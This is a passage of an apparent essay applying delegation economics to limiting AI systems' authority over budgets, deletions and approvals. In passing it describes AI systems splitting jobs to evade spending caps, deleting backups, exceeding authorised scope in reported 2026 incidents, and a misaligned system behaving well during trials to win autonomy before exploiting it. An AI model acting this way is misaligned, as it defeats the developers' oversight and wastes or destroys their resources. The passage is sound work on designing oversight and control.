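Earlier we suggested lifting the cap on one live job in fifty to measure the bias. This is reasonable for compute budgets, because the worst result is a wasted $1,000. Letting the system delete databases on a random sample of jobs would be reckless, because the experiment itself could cause the damage the limit is meant to prevent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) likewise points out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, which is a problem when some errors are permanent.

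Whether to permit an irreversible action depends on how rare the developer can show mistakes to be. Suppose deleting old files saves $50 each time, but a mistaken deletion costs $1 million. Permission is worthwhile only if fewer than one deletion in 20,000 is a mistake. The developer would need about 60,000 deletions in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident of this, and future deletions would have to resemble past ones. Few developers will have such a record for a new system, so they should exclude the action.

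A system can be allowed more mistakes when its actions are reversible. If a backup costs $1 per deletion and restoring the files costs $500, permission to delete is worthwhile even if almost one deletion in ten is a mistake. The backup must be out of the system's reach, or the system could delete it too.

Even when a permanent action looks worthwhile, it may be better to wait. Suppose storing the data from a finished job costs $20 a month. There is a 10% chance that a customer will need the data, in which case losing it would cost $500, and the developer will know within a month whether they do. Deleting it now has an expected cost of $50, and storing it for a year costs $240. Storing it for one month and then deciding costs $20. A rule that lets the system choose only between deleting the data now and keeping it for the year would exclude the cheapest option.

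A system can also ask a person before it acts. Plaut and colleagues let a learning agent ask a mentor for help and apply the answer to similar situations. Under standard assumptions, the agent's total regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of decisions, so it asks about a shrinking share of them. This would reduce the work of an employee who otherwise has to approve hundreds of requests a day.

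But the guarantee applies to an algorithm that asks whenever its rules require it. A system that prefers to delete files may not ask if it expects a refusal. The developer should therefore block irreversible actions until a person approves them, rather than let the system decide when to ask.

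## Choosing which options and which kinds of decision to permit

A compute budget is an amount, so a developer can limit it with a cap. But many of the decisions developers give AI systems are choices between distinct options, such as suppliers, code changes or medical treatments, which have no natural order from low to high. The developer has to specify which options the system may choose and which kinds of decision it may make at all.

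Suppose the developer asks its system to fix a slow program. The system finds several possible fixes and submits one. The developer can test that fix to see how well it works, but never learns which other fixes the system found.

### When the developer sees only the option chosen

*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies this situation. The principal can verify the characteristics of the project the agent chooses but doesn't know which other projects were available. In the budget problem, by contrast, every amount is available and the developer doesn't know which one is right.

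A developer can sometimes gain by refusing fixes that are worth having. Suppose a quick patch is worth $300 to the developer and a redesign is worth $800, but the system prefers the patch. If the developer accepts both, the system submits the patch whenever it has found one. If the developer refuses patches, the system submits the redesign if it has found one and nothing otherwise. Let p be the chance that a system with a patch has also found a redesign. Refusing patches gains the developer $500 with probability p and loses $300 with probability 1 − p, so it is better on average when p is above 37.5%.

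In the 2008 working version, Armstrong and Vickers illustrate the point with mergers. A regulator that values profits and consumer welfare equally could approve every merger that raises their total. A firm would then propose the most profitable of these mergers. If the regulator approves only mergers that don't harm consumers, it blocks some that would raise the total, but it may also lead a firm to propose a merger with a higher total than the one it would otherwise have chosen. For the same reason, a chief executive should not generally approve every investment that earns more than the cost of capital.

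The best rule in their model accepts a project only if it is worth at least a minimum amount to the principal (here, the developer), and that minimum can depend on how much the agent (the AI system) gains from the project. Among fixes that would benefit the system equally, the system cares only about how likely it is to have one the developer will accept, so the developer may as well accept those the developer values most.

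If the agent must work to find projects, the principal may have to accept some that go against its own interests, because stricter rules would give the agent too little reason to search.

### Why a simple minimum secures half

A minimum that varies with the system's gain requires the developer to know what the system wants. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) ask how well a principal can do without knowing this. In their main model, the agent draws a fixed number of candidates at random and submits one, which the principal accepts if it is worth more to the principal than a set minimum. The principal can always set a minimum that secures, on average, at least half the value it would get by seeing every candidate and taking the best, however much the agent's preferences differ from the principal's.

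The proof sets the minimum at m, the median value of the best candidate. Leaving ties aside, there is then a 50% chance that at least one candidate passes. The developer's average result has two parts:

- Half the time something passes, and the developer gets at least m. This contributes m/2.
- A candidate that passes is worth more than m by some excess. For any given candidate, the chance that none of the others pass is at least 50%. When none do, the system has nothing else to submit, so the developer collects the whole excess. If S is the sum of the candidates' expected excesses, this contributes at least S/2.

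The developer therefore averages at least (m + S)/2. The best candidate is never worth more than m plus its own excess, so a developer who always chose the best candidate would average at most m + S.

The argument comes from a problem about gambling. A gambler sees random offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, while a prophet sees them all in advance and takes the best. Mathematicians had already shown that a gambler who takes the first offer above a suitable minimum averages at least half as much as the prophet. Kleinberg and Kleinberg noticed that an agent's preferences play the same role as the order of the offers, because the principal gets whichever passing candidate the agent likes most, just as the gambler gets whichever passing offer comes first.

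Here are the average results when the system finds three fixes, each equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $1,000. Always choosing the most valuable fix would yield $750 on average.

| Minimum value | System whose tastes are unrelated to value | System that submits the worst fix that passes |
|---|---|---|
| none | $500 | $250 |
| $530 | $651 | $611 |
| $794 (the median, m) | $448 | $444 |

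Setting the minimum at the median is convenient for the proof but too strict in this example, where it does worse than no minimum if the system's preferences are merely unrelated to value. It still yields more than the guaranteed $375 in both columns. A minimum of $530 yields more than 80% of the value of perfect choice, even with the system in the last column.

Other cases come much closer to half. Suppose a routine fix worth $100 is always available, and there is a 1% chance of another worth $10,000. Always choosing the better available fix would yield $199 on average. If the system prefers the routine fix, a developer that accepts it gets $100 every time, while one that refuses it gets $10,000 one time in a hundred, which also averages $100.

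The developer can do better with more information. If the system's preferences are unrelated to the developer's values, a suitable minimum standard for fixes guarantees the developer at least 63% of the value of a perfect choice. If the developer can also see how much the system gains from the fix it submits, the guarantee rises towards about 74.5% as the number of candidate fixes grows. The developer then sets a higher standard for fixes that benefit the system more, much as in Armstrong and Vickers's rule.

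A guarantee of half also holds when the options are known in advance and the agent must pay to find out which ones work. The minimum then applies to each option's score, which is its value minus the result of dividing its checking cost by its chance of working. An option worth $800 that works half the time and costs $100 to check scores $600. One worth $900 that works one time in ten and costs $50 to check scores $400. If the agent can check only a limited number of options, the guarantee falls to about 32%.

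### What the guarantee needs

To choose the minimum, the developer must know how many candidates the system considers and how their values vary. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing how hard the agent searched matters more than knowing how much it likes the result. In the example with three fixes, if the system looks at only one and the developer keeps the $530 minimum, the average result falls from $651 to $360. A developer should therefore log the search as well as test the submission.

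The developer must also be able to measure what a submission is worth. If tests are expensive and the developer rarely runs them, the system can misreport that worth. In their reading list on delegated choice, Hajiaghayi and Shin describe a model of costly inspection in which no rule guarantees a fixed share of the value that perfect choice would give. They also note that no rule can guarantee this with a single agent if the principal knows nothing about how values vary.

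Competition between several agents can sometimes make up for that ignorance. In one model, each agent proposes an option and only the winner gains anything, so the agents have a reason to propose something the principal will like. It is unclear how far this applies to several copies of one AI system. If every copy wants the same option to win and doesn't care which copy proposes it, they have no reason to compete.

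The guarantee also assumes that the agent would rather have a submission accepted than have none. This fits a system that wants its favourite fix in place, but one that wanted to do harm could withhold every good fix and submit nothing.

### When the developer can only rule options out

The developer often can't test how good the system's choice is. If the system picks a supplier for the year, the developer may learn how good the choice was only when the year is over, if at all. But the developer can still rule out some suppliers beforehand.

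*Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) models this case. Each option has a value that both sides care about but only the agent can see. It also has a known bias, the extra amount the agent gains from that option. In one example, a firm buys a machine for a specialist to use. The specialist knows how good each brand is but doesn't pay for it, so each brand's bias equals its price. The paper studies threshold rules, which permit every option whose bias is below some level and which, in the machine example, amount to setting a budget.

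Suppose an AI system chooses among three suppliers, each equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $1,000 to the developer. The system values the first two correctly but overvalues the third by $1,000, perhaps because its training data contained a lot of that supplier's documentation. If all three are on the list, the system always picks the third, and the developer gets $500 on average. If the developer removes the third, the system picks the better of the other two, which averages $667. Always picking the best of all three would average $750.

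With a smaller bias, the favourite may be worth keeping. If b is the bias for the third supplier, with 1 standing for $1,000, the average result from a free choice is

3/4 − b²/2 + b⁴/4.

| Bias for the third supplier | All three permitted | Third excluded |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $730 | $667 |
| $400 | $676 | $667 |
| $600 | $602 | $667 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $667 |

The two policies are equally good at a bias of about $428. Below that, permitting the third supplier is better, because the system's occasional bad choices of it lose less money than the developer would lose by excluding it when it really is best. The developer loses less by excluding a favoured supplier when there are more alternatives. With ten suppliers that the system doesn't favour, adding an eleventh that it does favour would raise the average result by less than $8, even if the system always chose the best one.

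The developer can sometimes do better with a menu that is not a threshold. An option with a moderate bias and a reliably low value can draw the system away from better ones, so the developer may want to remove it while keeping an option with a larger bias. But finding the best menu is computationally hard. With thirty options, there are more than a billion possible menus but at most thirty thresholds. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that if the options' values are independent, the best threshold gives the developer at least a third of what the best menu would.

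The proof uses the fact that leaving a favoured option on the menu can benefit the developer. If the largest bias on the menu is $400, the system can always get at least $400 by its own reckoning, so any unbiased option it picks instead must be worth at least $400 to the developer. The proof divides the value of the best menu into this secured part and the remainder. A threshold set at the largest bias on the best menu earns at least the remainder, and a stricter threshold earns at least half of the secured part. The best menu is therefore worth at most three times what the better of the two thresholds earns.

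The guarantee of a third weakens in two cases. If the agent has an outside option (something it can do that the principal cannot forbid) whose value varies unpredictably, thresholds have no fixed guarantee, although they do badly only if the best menu relies on enormous and extremely rare values. If the options' values move together, as they might if a chip shortage hit several suppliers at once, the guarantee gets weaker as the rarest combination of values becomes less likely.

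Even the best menu can fall far short of perfect choice. Suppose there are ten suppliers, each with a 10% chance of being worth $1,000 and otherwise worthless, and the system's biases for any two of them differ by more than $1,000. Always choosing the best supplier would yield $651 on average. But the system picks its favourite on the menu whatever the suppliers are worth, so every menu yields $100 on average. If the developer could test the system's choice, it would refuse worthless suppliers and average $651. Paying for a way to test the system's choices may therefore be worth more than a long effort to improve the menu.

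### Many similar decisions at once

The rules discussed so far apply to one choice at a time. When the system makes many similar choices, the developer can also limit them as a group. Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* (2014) studies which rules do best in the worst case when a principal delegates several decisions. A group limit, such as a quota on approvals, can help when nobody knows what the agent wants.

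Suppose the system reviews 100 code changes, and each is equally likely to be worth any amount from −$500 to $500. The developer wants it to approve only those worth more than zero, which would bring in $12,500 on average. If the system valued the act of approving at an extra $300, it would approve every change worth more than −$300, or about 80 of them. If it instead disliked approving by $300, it would approve only those worth more than $300, or about 20. In either case, the developer would gain $8,000 on average.

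The developer can instead require exactly 50 approvals. The extra $300 per approval now adds $15,000 to every selection the system could make, so it no longer affects which one the system prefers. Both systems approve the best 50, and the developer gains $12,376 without knowing which system it has. A maximum of 50 would restrain only the eager system, because the reluctant one could still approve 20.

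The remaining shortfall of $124 arises because a batch rarely contains exactly 50 good changes. In small batches, the shortfall is a larger share of the ideal gain. With ten changes and five approvals, the developer gets 91% of the ideal gain, and with two changes and one approval, only 67%.

The same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose the system has $50,000 to divide among 100 jobs, with every size equally common. With a bias of $200, it would like to give each job $200 more than it merits, but it can't afford to. Under squared losses, it does best by spreading the shortfall evenly, so each job gets what it merits plus or minus the same small adjustment. The typical error is about $29, compared with $171 under the best cap on individual jobs. The developer doesn't need to know the size of the bias, as long as the system would otherwise overspend.

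This is a large improvement, but it depends on the system seeing all the jobs before it divides the money. If jobs arrive one by one, the system has to guess what later jobs will need, and it may leave too little for the last ones. The developer must also know how much the average job merits. If this batch merits only $400 per job on average, a $50,000 total lets the system overspend by an average of $100 per job.

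A quota of approvals fails in the same way when the batch is worse than usual. If the changes are worth between −$800 and $200, only about 20 are worth approving. A system that must approve 50 loses the developer about $2,500, when it could have gained $2,000 by approving only those 20.

Quotas also do little about favouritism within the batch. If half the changes add features and the system values each of those at an extra $1,000, it fills all 50 places with new features, good or bad, and the developer gains nothing on average. Separate quotas of 25 for features and 25 for everything else would restore the gain to about $12,250, but the developer has to know which distinction the system cares about. A system that can rewrite the changes may also evade the quota by combining several into one.

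A hostile system would approve the worst 50 and cost the developer $12,376. The treatment quotas in *Friend or Foe* had this problem, so the designer there also restricted what the AI could learn.

### Trusting a system with every decision

A developer that has found good rules for code changes and suppliers will want to know how many other kinds of decision it can hand over. If the system shares the developer's values, handing over every kind requires the total trust described earlier. Herrmann and colleagues also prove how much agreement is required when values may differ.

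If the developer could learn exactly what the system believes and wants, it should be willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if it would then never prefer one action to another unless the system did too. The system may start out better informed, but the developer must end up ranking the actions as the system does. The developer's beliefs must also follow the system's, so if the system thinks rain is more likely than snow, the developer must come to think rain is at least as likely as snow.

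The condition is strict because "every possible decision" includes decisions designed around a single disagreement. Suppose that in one situation the system prefers action A, but the developer would prefer B if it knew everything the system knows. If a decision offers only a choice between A and B in that situation, and every option leads to the same result in all other situations, the developer does worse by delegating it. For example, a compute system with a $200 bias fails the test when it must choose between $400 and $600 for a $400 job, because it would choose $600.

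The theorem assumes that the system is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that it might take either of two actions when it is indifferent between them. Most importantly, it assumes that any two actions can be combined into a third, such as "do A if it rains and B otherwise". Real jobs rarely offer such a range of choices. If the compute system handles only jobs that merit $100 or $900, and may spend only those two amounts, its $200 bias never changes its choice.

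### Trusting it with a restricted class

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the value of a restricted class with a bet on rain. The bet costs x dollars and pays $1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain has a 50% chance. The agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%, and the principal believes the agent is badly underconfident, with rain certain whenever it says 60% and impossible whenever it says 40%.

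If the bet costs between 40 and 60 cents, the agent accepts exactly when it is going to rain, which is ideal for the principal. Below 40 cents the agent always accepts, and above 60 cents it always refuses, as the principal would have done without advice. So delegating this bet never leaves the principal worse off.

The agent and the principal still disagree. At a price of 90 cents, an agent that says 60% refuses the bet, while a principal that heard the 60% would know that rain was certain and would accept. The disagreement does no harm as long as the principal faces only ordinary bets on rain. But if somebody offers a 90-cent bet that is void unless the agent says 60%, the principal should accept, because it wins 10 cents half the time and otherwise loses nothing. The agent refuses, so delegation is the worse choice. Herrmann and colleagues make clear that this is a disagreement about beliefs,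 since the agent shares the principal's values.

When values differ too, the principal can compare average results over the decisions it expects to face. In another of their examples, a box contains −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability. A principal deciding alone does best by always opening it, for an average of $2. The agent learns one amount that is not in the box. If it shared the principal's values, this information would raise the average to $2.33. But the agent overvalues every payoff by $4 half the time and undervalues it by $3 the other half, so it opens some boxes it should leave shut and leaves shut some it should open. The average falls to $1.92, slightly below the $2 the principal gets alone, so the principal should keep the decision. A slightly better informed agent with the same distorted values might be worth using.

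An average over several kinds of task can hide poor performance on one of them, though. A system could set compute budgets well enough to offset its poor choices of supplier. Delegating both decisions would then be better than delegating neither, but delegating only the budgets would be better still.

### A system that meets different problems

An AI system may also face decisions that its developer never would. It can search thousands of suppliers where an employee would call three, or negotiate with other automated systems around the clock. Herrmann and colleagues point out that the developer must then compare its own choices on the problems it would face with the system's choices on the problems the system would face.

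In their example, a principal can reach three boxes, and an agent can reach those three and two more. Both have the same beliefs and values, and both open any box whose average payoff is zero or more. The principal's boxes have average payoffs of $2, $0 and −$1.67. It leaves the last one shut, so it averages $0.67 across the three. The two extra boxes pay $2.50 and $5 on average, which raises the agent's average to $1.90 across all five. The principal would gain by delegating even if the agent kept $1 each time as a fee. An agent with somewhat different values can therefore be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one with fewer options.

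Widening the agent's reach can also harm the principal. A sixth box might cost the principal $10, and the agent might want to open it for its own reasons. If all six boxes were equally common, the average would fall to about −$0.08, and the principal should keep the decision. The principal could not predict this from the agent's behaviour on the first five boxes.

Developers partly control reach by deciding which tools, accounts and contacts a system gets. A compute system that gains the power to sign contracts with cloud providers faces new decisions, so the developer should treat a new tool as a new request for permission. For frequent, low-stakes decisions, the developer can sometimes settle such a request by experiment, deciding some cases itself, delegating others, and gradually favouring whichever works better. Herrmann and colleagues report that simple learning methods of this kind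 moved towards the right choice in their simulations.

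## Enforcing the limit and revising it as preferences change

A delegation set assumes that the system cannot act outside it and that the developer will not overrule what the system chooses inside it. A cap based on an audit also assumes that the system's bias has not changed since the developer measured it.

### When the limit may not hold

A developer can enforce an $800 cap by instructing the system to spend no more than that, but this works only if the system complies. The developer can also have the cloud provider refuse larger charges, though the system might still split one job into two and spend $600 on each.

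In 2026 several AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Neither case shows how often something as simple as a payment limit would fail, but both are evidence against assuming that it never would.

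Suppose the cap fails at random on one job in ten, and the system then spends its preferred amount. With a bias of $200, the developer's loss is 0.0293 when the cap holds and 0.0400 when it fails, so the average is 0.0304. The best cap is still $800, but it reduces the average loss by 10% less than a cap that always holds.

The result changes if getting round the cap does damage of its own, for example because the system uses somebody else's password. Let K be that damage, on a scale where 1 is the loss from a $1,000 error, and let e be the chance that the system gets round the cap on a job where the cap binds. Raising the cap now has an extra benefit, because it leaves fewer jobs on which the system has a reason to try. The best binding cap satisfies

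(1 − c)² = b² − eK/(1 − e).

When e is 1%, the best cap rises from $800 to $827 if K is 1 and to $859 if K is 2. Once K passes about 3, every cap does worse than full discretion. If K is 10, an $800 cap loses 0.069, while full discretion loses 0.040.

I don't think this justifies removing the cap. If better enforcement lowers e from 1% to 0.1%, the best cap when K is 10 is again about $827, and the loss falls to 0.033. Adjusting the cap by a few dollars would gain the developer far less. The calculation also assumes that the system breaks out only when it wants more money. METR judged that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. A larger budget would not have removed that motive.

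### Keeping the promise not to overrule

A developer that knows the system's bias can gain on any single job by cutting what the system requests. The delegation models assume the developer has promised not to do this, but a developer that owns the account can always change its mind. Alonso and Matouschek quote a description of delegated decision rights as "loaned, not owned".

*Relational Delegation* examines when the developer would keep the promise anyway. The principal in the model faces a new agent in each period. Every agent has the same bias and handles one decision, but can see how the principal treated earlier agents. If the principal ever breaks its promise, later agents stop trusting it, and it gets only what it could learn from advice. The principal therefore weighs the immediate gain from breaking the promise against the lasting loss that follows.

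Let δ be the weight the developer gives to the next job relative to the current one. The weights on all future jobs add up to δ/(1 − δ). Under a cap, the most the developer can gain by overruling once is b², so it keeps its promise if

b² ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (loss with advice − loss with the cap).

For jobs of every size, this gives:

| Bias | Gain from overruling once | Loss with the best cap | Loss with advice | Smallest δ that sustains the cap |
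|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.0159 | 16% |
| $100 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0308 | 31% |
| $200 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0608 | 56% |
| $300 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 | 75% |
| $400 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 | 95% |

A larger bias makes the promise harder to keep because the developer saves more by breaking it. When the bias is $400, the relationship is also worth little, since a fixed budget does almost as well. Full discretion has no advantage here because it creates the same temptation as a cap. A developer that could keep its promise under full discretion could also keep it under a cap, and would lose less.

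A developer that gives too little weight to the future can still promise a short menu. Suppose the bias is $200 and δ is one seventh. The developer can credibly offer a choice of $150 or $650. The system takes $150 for jobs that merit less than $200 and $650 for the rest. When the developer hears that a job is small, it would prefer to spend $100, the average amount such jobs merit, but saving $50 isn't worth the loss of trust. The loss is 0.046 with the menu and 0.061 with advice alone. Alonso and Matouschek compare such menus to a dean's rule that a department may make either two junior job offers or one senior offer, and no other combination.

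An impatient principal can instead outsource the decision, permanently giving the agent full discretion that nobody can overrule. With a $200 bias, outsourcing loses 0.040, which is less than the best credible menu loses when δ is below about 35%. It would be a poor choice for an AI system, because the developer could not restrict the system if its bias later grew.

A developer that runs hundreds of similar jobs a day has a δ close to 1, so the condition looks easy to meet, but the person who approves the requests may care mostly about this month's bill. The threat of lost trust also works only if the system can learn, from records or later training, how the developer treated earlier requests.

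### What happens when the developer refuses

Many organisations let one party propose a decision and another approve or refuse it. *Veto-based delegation* (Mylovanov, 2008) shows that how well this works for the principal depends on what happens after a refusal. With the right default, a principal that can only accept or refuse a proposal can get the same result as one that binds itself to the best delegation set. Dessein's finding that a veto usually makes the principal worse off therefore does not always count against this arrangement.

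With a $200 bias, the right default is $800. Suppose the system requests $600 for a $400 job. If the developer refuses, the job gets $800, which is $400 too much, so the developer approves the $600. If the system requests $900, the developer infers that the job merits $700 and refuses, because $800 is closer. The system therefore gets any amount it wants up to $800 and never more, as it would under an $800 cap. The developer has no temptation to break the rule, because each approval or refusal is already its best response.

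Other defaults for refused jobs fail. If a refused job gets $500, the developer will refuse every request between $500 and $900, since $500 is closer to what the job merits than the request is. If a refused job gets nothing, which is how most approval systems work, the developer will refuse requests below $400, and the system will have a reason to inflate those requests. A default of $900 works like a $900 cap, because a system that wants more than $800 can get $900 by asking for something the developer will refuse.

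The 2005 version of Mylovanov's paper uses this to explain Dessein's result. When the default is fixed at p₀, full discretion is better than a veto if the bias is at most (1 − p₀)/3. With a $200 bias, this condition holds for every default up to $400. The veto is always better than full discretion when the default is above $800.

The developer must also give up the power to substitute its own figure. Mylovanov proves that, except under full discretion, efficient outcomes require the principal to have exactly one alternative within the agent's permitted range: the highest amount. If the approval screen lets the developer enter a smaller budget, the developer will use that option to correct the bias on each job, and the system will adjust its requests. The screen should offer only "approve" and "pay $800".

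This equivalence can break down for a system that overspends on small jobs and underspends on large ones. It also concerns an agent that always needs some budget. In *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, a veto beats delegation, however far preferences diverge, if the veto leads the agent to drop poor projects it would otherwise carry out and such projects are common enough. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, consider an agent that wants the same thing whatever the job merits. They find that a veto that preserves the status quo is an optimal rule for such an agent when the principal is more averse than the agent to the risks of departing from the status quo.

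### Approvals without scrutiny

Under Mylovanov's rule, a system that understands the rule never requests more than $800, so the developer approves every request. An employee who clicks "approve" without reading produces the same record, so a 100% approval rate cannot show whether anyone is checking.

The developer can test whether a reviewer is checking requests carefully by planting some that should be refused. If a reviewer catches half of these, the chance that five in a row get through is about 3%. The planted requests should look like ordinary ones but never reach the live account.

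The default when the reviewer does nothing also matters. Mylovanov describes two procedures in the British Parliament, one in which a regulation takes effect only if Parliament approves it and another in which it becomes law unless Parliament objects within 40 days. If the reviewer is absent, a rule like the first stops all work, while a rule like the second permits everything. The US Congress has used a mixture, releasing part of a $340 million appropriation for a visitor-tracking programme while holding back $160 million until its committees approved a spending plan.

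A program can apply the $800 rule to compute budgets as well as a person who knows only the size of the request. A person can do better only by finding out how much the job merits, which Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal has no time to do. An employee who reviews 500 requests in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each, but reviewing a random sample of 50 would allow nearly ten minutes for each.

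If the employee can work out the right budget in ten minutes, they can set the budget themselves on one job in ten and leave the rest to the cap, which lowers the average loss from 0.0293 to 0.0264. The system gains nothing by changing its requests, because they have no effect on the jobs the employee inspects. The inspections also provide new measurements of the bias, which quickly approving every request does not.

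### When the bias moves

The assumption that preferences stay fixed is doubtful for an AI system. Its bias can change when the developer installs a new version, when its instructions or circumstances change, or when its behaviour drifts during a long task. The developer can foresee only some of these changes, so the remedies differ.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, more capable models had a stronger tendency to avoid tedious work. This is a reason to expect a bias to change when a developer upgrades to a new version, though Wang and colleagues did not follow one product through successive updates or measure spending.

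Suppose the bias is $200 at the last audit, and each update then raises or lowers it by $50 with equal chance. The average stays at $200, but the variance grows by 0.0025 with every update. The best common cap depends on the average squared bias, so it falls:

| Updates since the audit | Average squared bias | Best cap | Value of a new audit, per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0400 | $800 | none |
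| 1 | 0.0425 | $794 | $0.49 |
| 2 | 0.0450 | $788 | $0.97 |
| 3 | 0.0475 | $782 | $1.43 |
| 4 | 0.0500 | $776 | $1.88 |

The last column gives the benefit of learning the new bias and resetting the cap to match, assuming that a $1,000 error costs the developer $1,000, so that a loss of 0.001 is worth $1. Lowering the cap to $776 after four updates, without a new audit, saves only about $0.12 per job. A developer that has let four updates pass should therefore focus on measuring the bias again. With 1,000 jobs between updates, an audit after every update pays for itself if it costs less than about $490.

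Drift in one direction is much more serious. If each of the four updates raises the bias by $50, perhaps because each round of training rewards finished jobs without penalizing spending, the bias reaches $400. Keeping the old $800 cap then results in a loss of 0.088, more than the 0.083 loss from giving every job $500.

To check for such a change, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same 50 jobs, without a cap, and compare the budgets. It doesn't need to work out what budget each job merits. If budgets for the same job vary with a standard deviation of $72, as in the earlier audit, the average difference has a standard error of about $14, so a $50 shift would usually be clear. The comparison measures only the change in bias, so any error in the original audit carries over to the new estimate.

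New instructions or circumstances can change an AI system's choices. In Park's experiment, commercial pressure reversed some of the models' cautious choices. A budget system may likewise start to spend more if it is told that a deadline is close.

Suppose the bias is $100 under ordinary instructions and $300 when a deadline is close, and the two settings are equally common. The best single cap is $776, with a loss of 0.0332. Separate caps of $900 for ordinary jobs and $700 for urgent ones reduce the loss to 0.0313. The developer wrote the instructions, so it knows which cap applies and needs only one audit for each setting. The developer, not the system, should mark jobs as urgent, since the system could otherwise choose its own cap by changing the label.

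A developer can test whether a system's preference for spending grows during a session by giving it the same job early in some sessions and late in others. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent as the models took more actions, but this inconsistency is not evidence that the preference grows.

Suppose the test shows that the bias rises steadily from zero to $400 while the system sets budgets for 100 jobs in a row. The best single cap is $769, with a loss of 0.0345. Lowering the cap job by job to match the bias reduces the loss to 0.0320. If the developer instead starts a new session after 50 jobs, and the bias begins again from zero, it never exceeds $200. A single cap of $885 then gives a loss of only 0.0110. Restarting discards whatever the system learned in the first 50 jobs, but here limiting the drift reduces the loss far more than adjusting the cap to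 follow it.

### Whether good conduct earns more autonomy

A developer that is unsure of a new system may start it on small jobs and give it larger ones if the results look right, as many employers do with new staff. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a party with unknown motives. That party can demonstrate its reliability only through its actions, so it benefits from building a reputation by being accurate and useful. The paper also describes when the party benefits from exploiting that reputation.

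Suppose there is an 80% chance that the system shares the developer's preferences and a 20% chance that it is misaligned. It spends one month on small jobs, where a misaligned system could gain $50 by overspending. If it overspends, the developer stops using it. Otherwise, it spends a second month on large jobs, where a misaligned system could gain $500 by overspending.

A misaligned system that cares about the second month will not give up $500 for $50. It behaves perfectly in the first month, just as an aligned system would. The chance that a system with a clean record is misaligned is therefore

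(0.2 × 1)/(0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 20%,

the same as before the trial. The developer has learned nothing about which system it has, although the prospect of larger jobs did keep the first month's bills honest.

Suppose that in the second month an aligned system is worth $200 to the developer and a misaligned one costs it $500. If the chance of misalignment is 20%, giving the system the large jobs is worth $60 on average, the same as before the trial. If the chance is 40%, a developer that always rewards a clean record with the large jobs loses $80 on average.

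Refusing the large jobs to every system would not be stable either. A misaligned system would then have no reason to wait and would overspend in the first month, so a clean record would be good evidence of alignment after all. In equilibrium, the misaligned system behaves well 60% of the time, and the developer grants the large jobs to a system with a clean record only 10% of the time. A clean record then lowers the developer's estimate of the chance of misalignment from 40% to 29%, where the developer is indifferent between granting and refusing the large jobs.

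### Why gradual promotion teaches so little

The misaligned system waits because the stakes are growing. Suppose it can exploit the developer only once before losing its autonomy, and it values a gain next month at 90% of the same gain now. It waits if next month's gain would be more than about 11% larger. A developer that doubles the stakes every month therefore gives it a reason to behave until the last increase. If the stakes stay at $500, waiting only makes the gain less valuable to the system, so it overspends at once and the developer finds out.

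A trial is more informative when it offers the system the same temptation as the real work, but it can then do more harm if the system turns out to be misaligned. The developer can accept that risk for a bounded decision such as the compute budget, but often not for decisions that could cause permanent harm. A record of small successes is also least informative about those decisions.

Li (2022), in *Incentives, Information, and Dynamic Games*, reaches a related result in a two-period delegation model where the principal doesn't know the agent's bias. The principal is more likely to learn the bias if it permits more actions, and in some settings its best choice is to make sure it does. A tight compute cap hides the bias on every job where the cap binds.

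A long clean record is more convincing if a misaligned system cannot keep up its good behaviour. Starting from a 20% chance of misalignment, the table gives the chance that remains after a clean record, for different rates at which a misaligned system slips:

| Chance of a visible slip on each job | After 20 clean jobs | After 200 clean jobs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 17% | 3% |
| 5% | 8% | below 0.01% |
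| 20% | 0.3% | below 0.01% |

The number of jobs a system has completed without misbehaving matters much less than how likely a misaligned system would have been to misbehave on them. A developer that assumes a misaligned system would misbehave on 5% of jobs will be almost certain its system is aligned after 200 clean jobs, but if the true rate is zero, those jobs provide no evidence. An update also weakens an old record. If an update has a 5% chance of making an aligned system misaligned, the chance that a system is misaligned rises from 0.3% to about 5%.

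### Other reasons to extend or withdraw autonomy

Good results can justify more autonomy without showing anything about the system's preferences. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) studies an agent that knows more about a project's prospects than the principal does and wants to keep experimenting for longer. According to Guo's slides for the paper, the best rule is a sliding deadline. The agent has complete freedom before the deadline and none after it, and the principal extends the deadline whenever encouraging news arrives.

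In one version of the model, a good project produces successes at random times and a bad one never does, so both sides grow more pessimistic while they wait. Each side wants to stop when its estimate of the chance that the project is good falls below a cutoff. From Guo's formula for the cutoffs, the agent's preferred stopping time is later than the principal's by

ln(ηₐ/ηₚ)/λ,

where λ is the rate of success of a good project and ηₐ and ηₚ are the ratios of net benefit to cost for the agent and the principal. If a good project succeeds once a day on average and the agent's ratio is three times the principal's, the agent wants to continue for 1.1 days longer, however promising it thought the project was at the start. This is the constant bias of the compute budget again, measured in days.

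The deadline works like a cap. An agent with modest expectations stops before the deadline, though later than the principal would like, while the most optimistic agents continue until the deadline stops them. Guo also finds that the rule is time-consistent, meaning the principal has no wish to change it later, so it doesn't create the temptation to overrule that Alonso and Matouschek describe. But the principal knows the agent's preferences throughout, and the news that extends the deadline is about the project. Guo's result therefore supports giving more compute to a job that is producing results, but it gives no reason to trust the system more on the next job.

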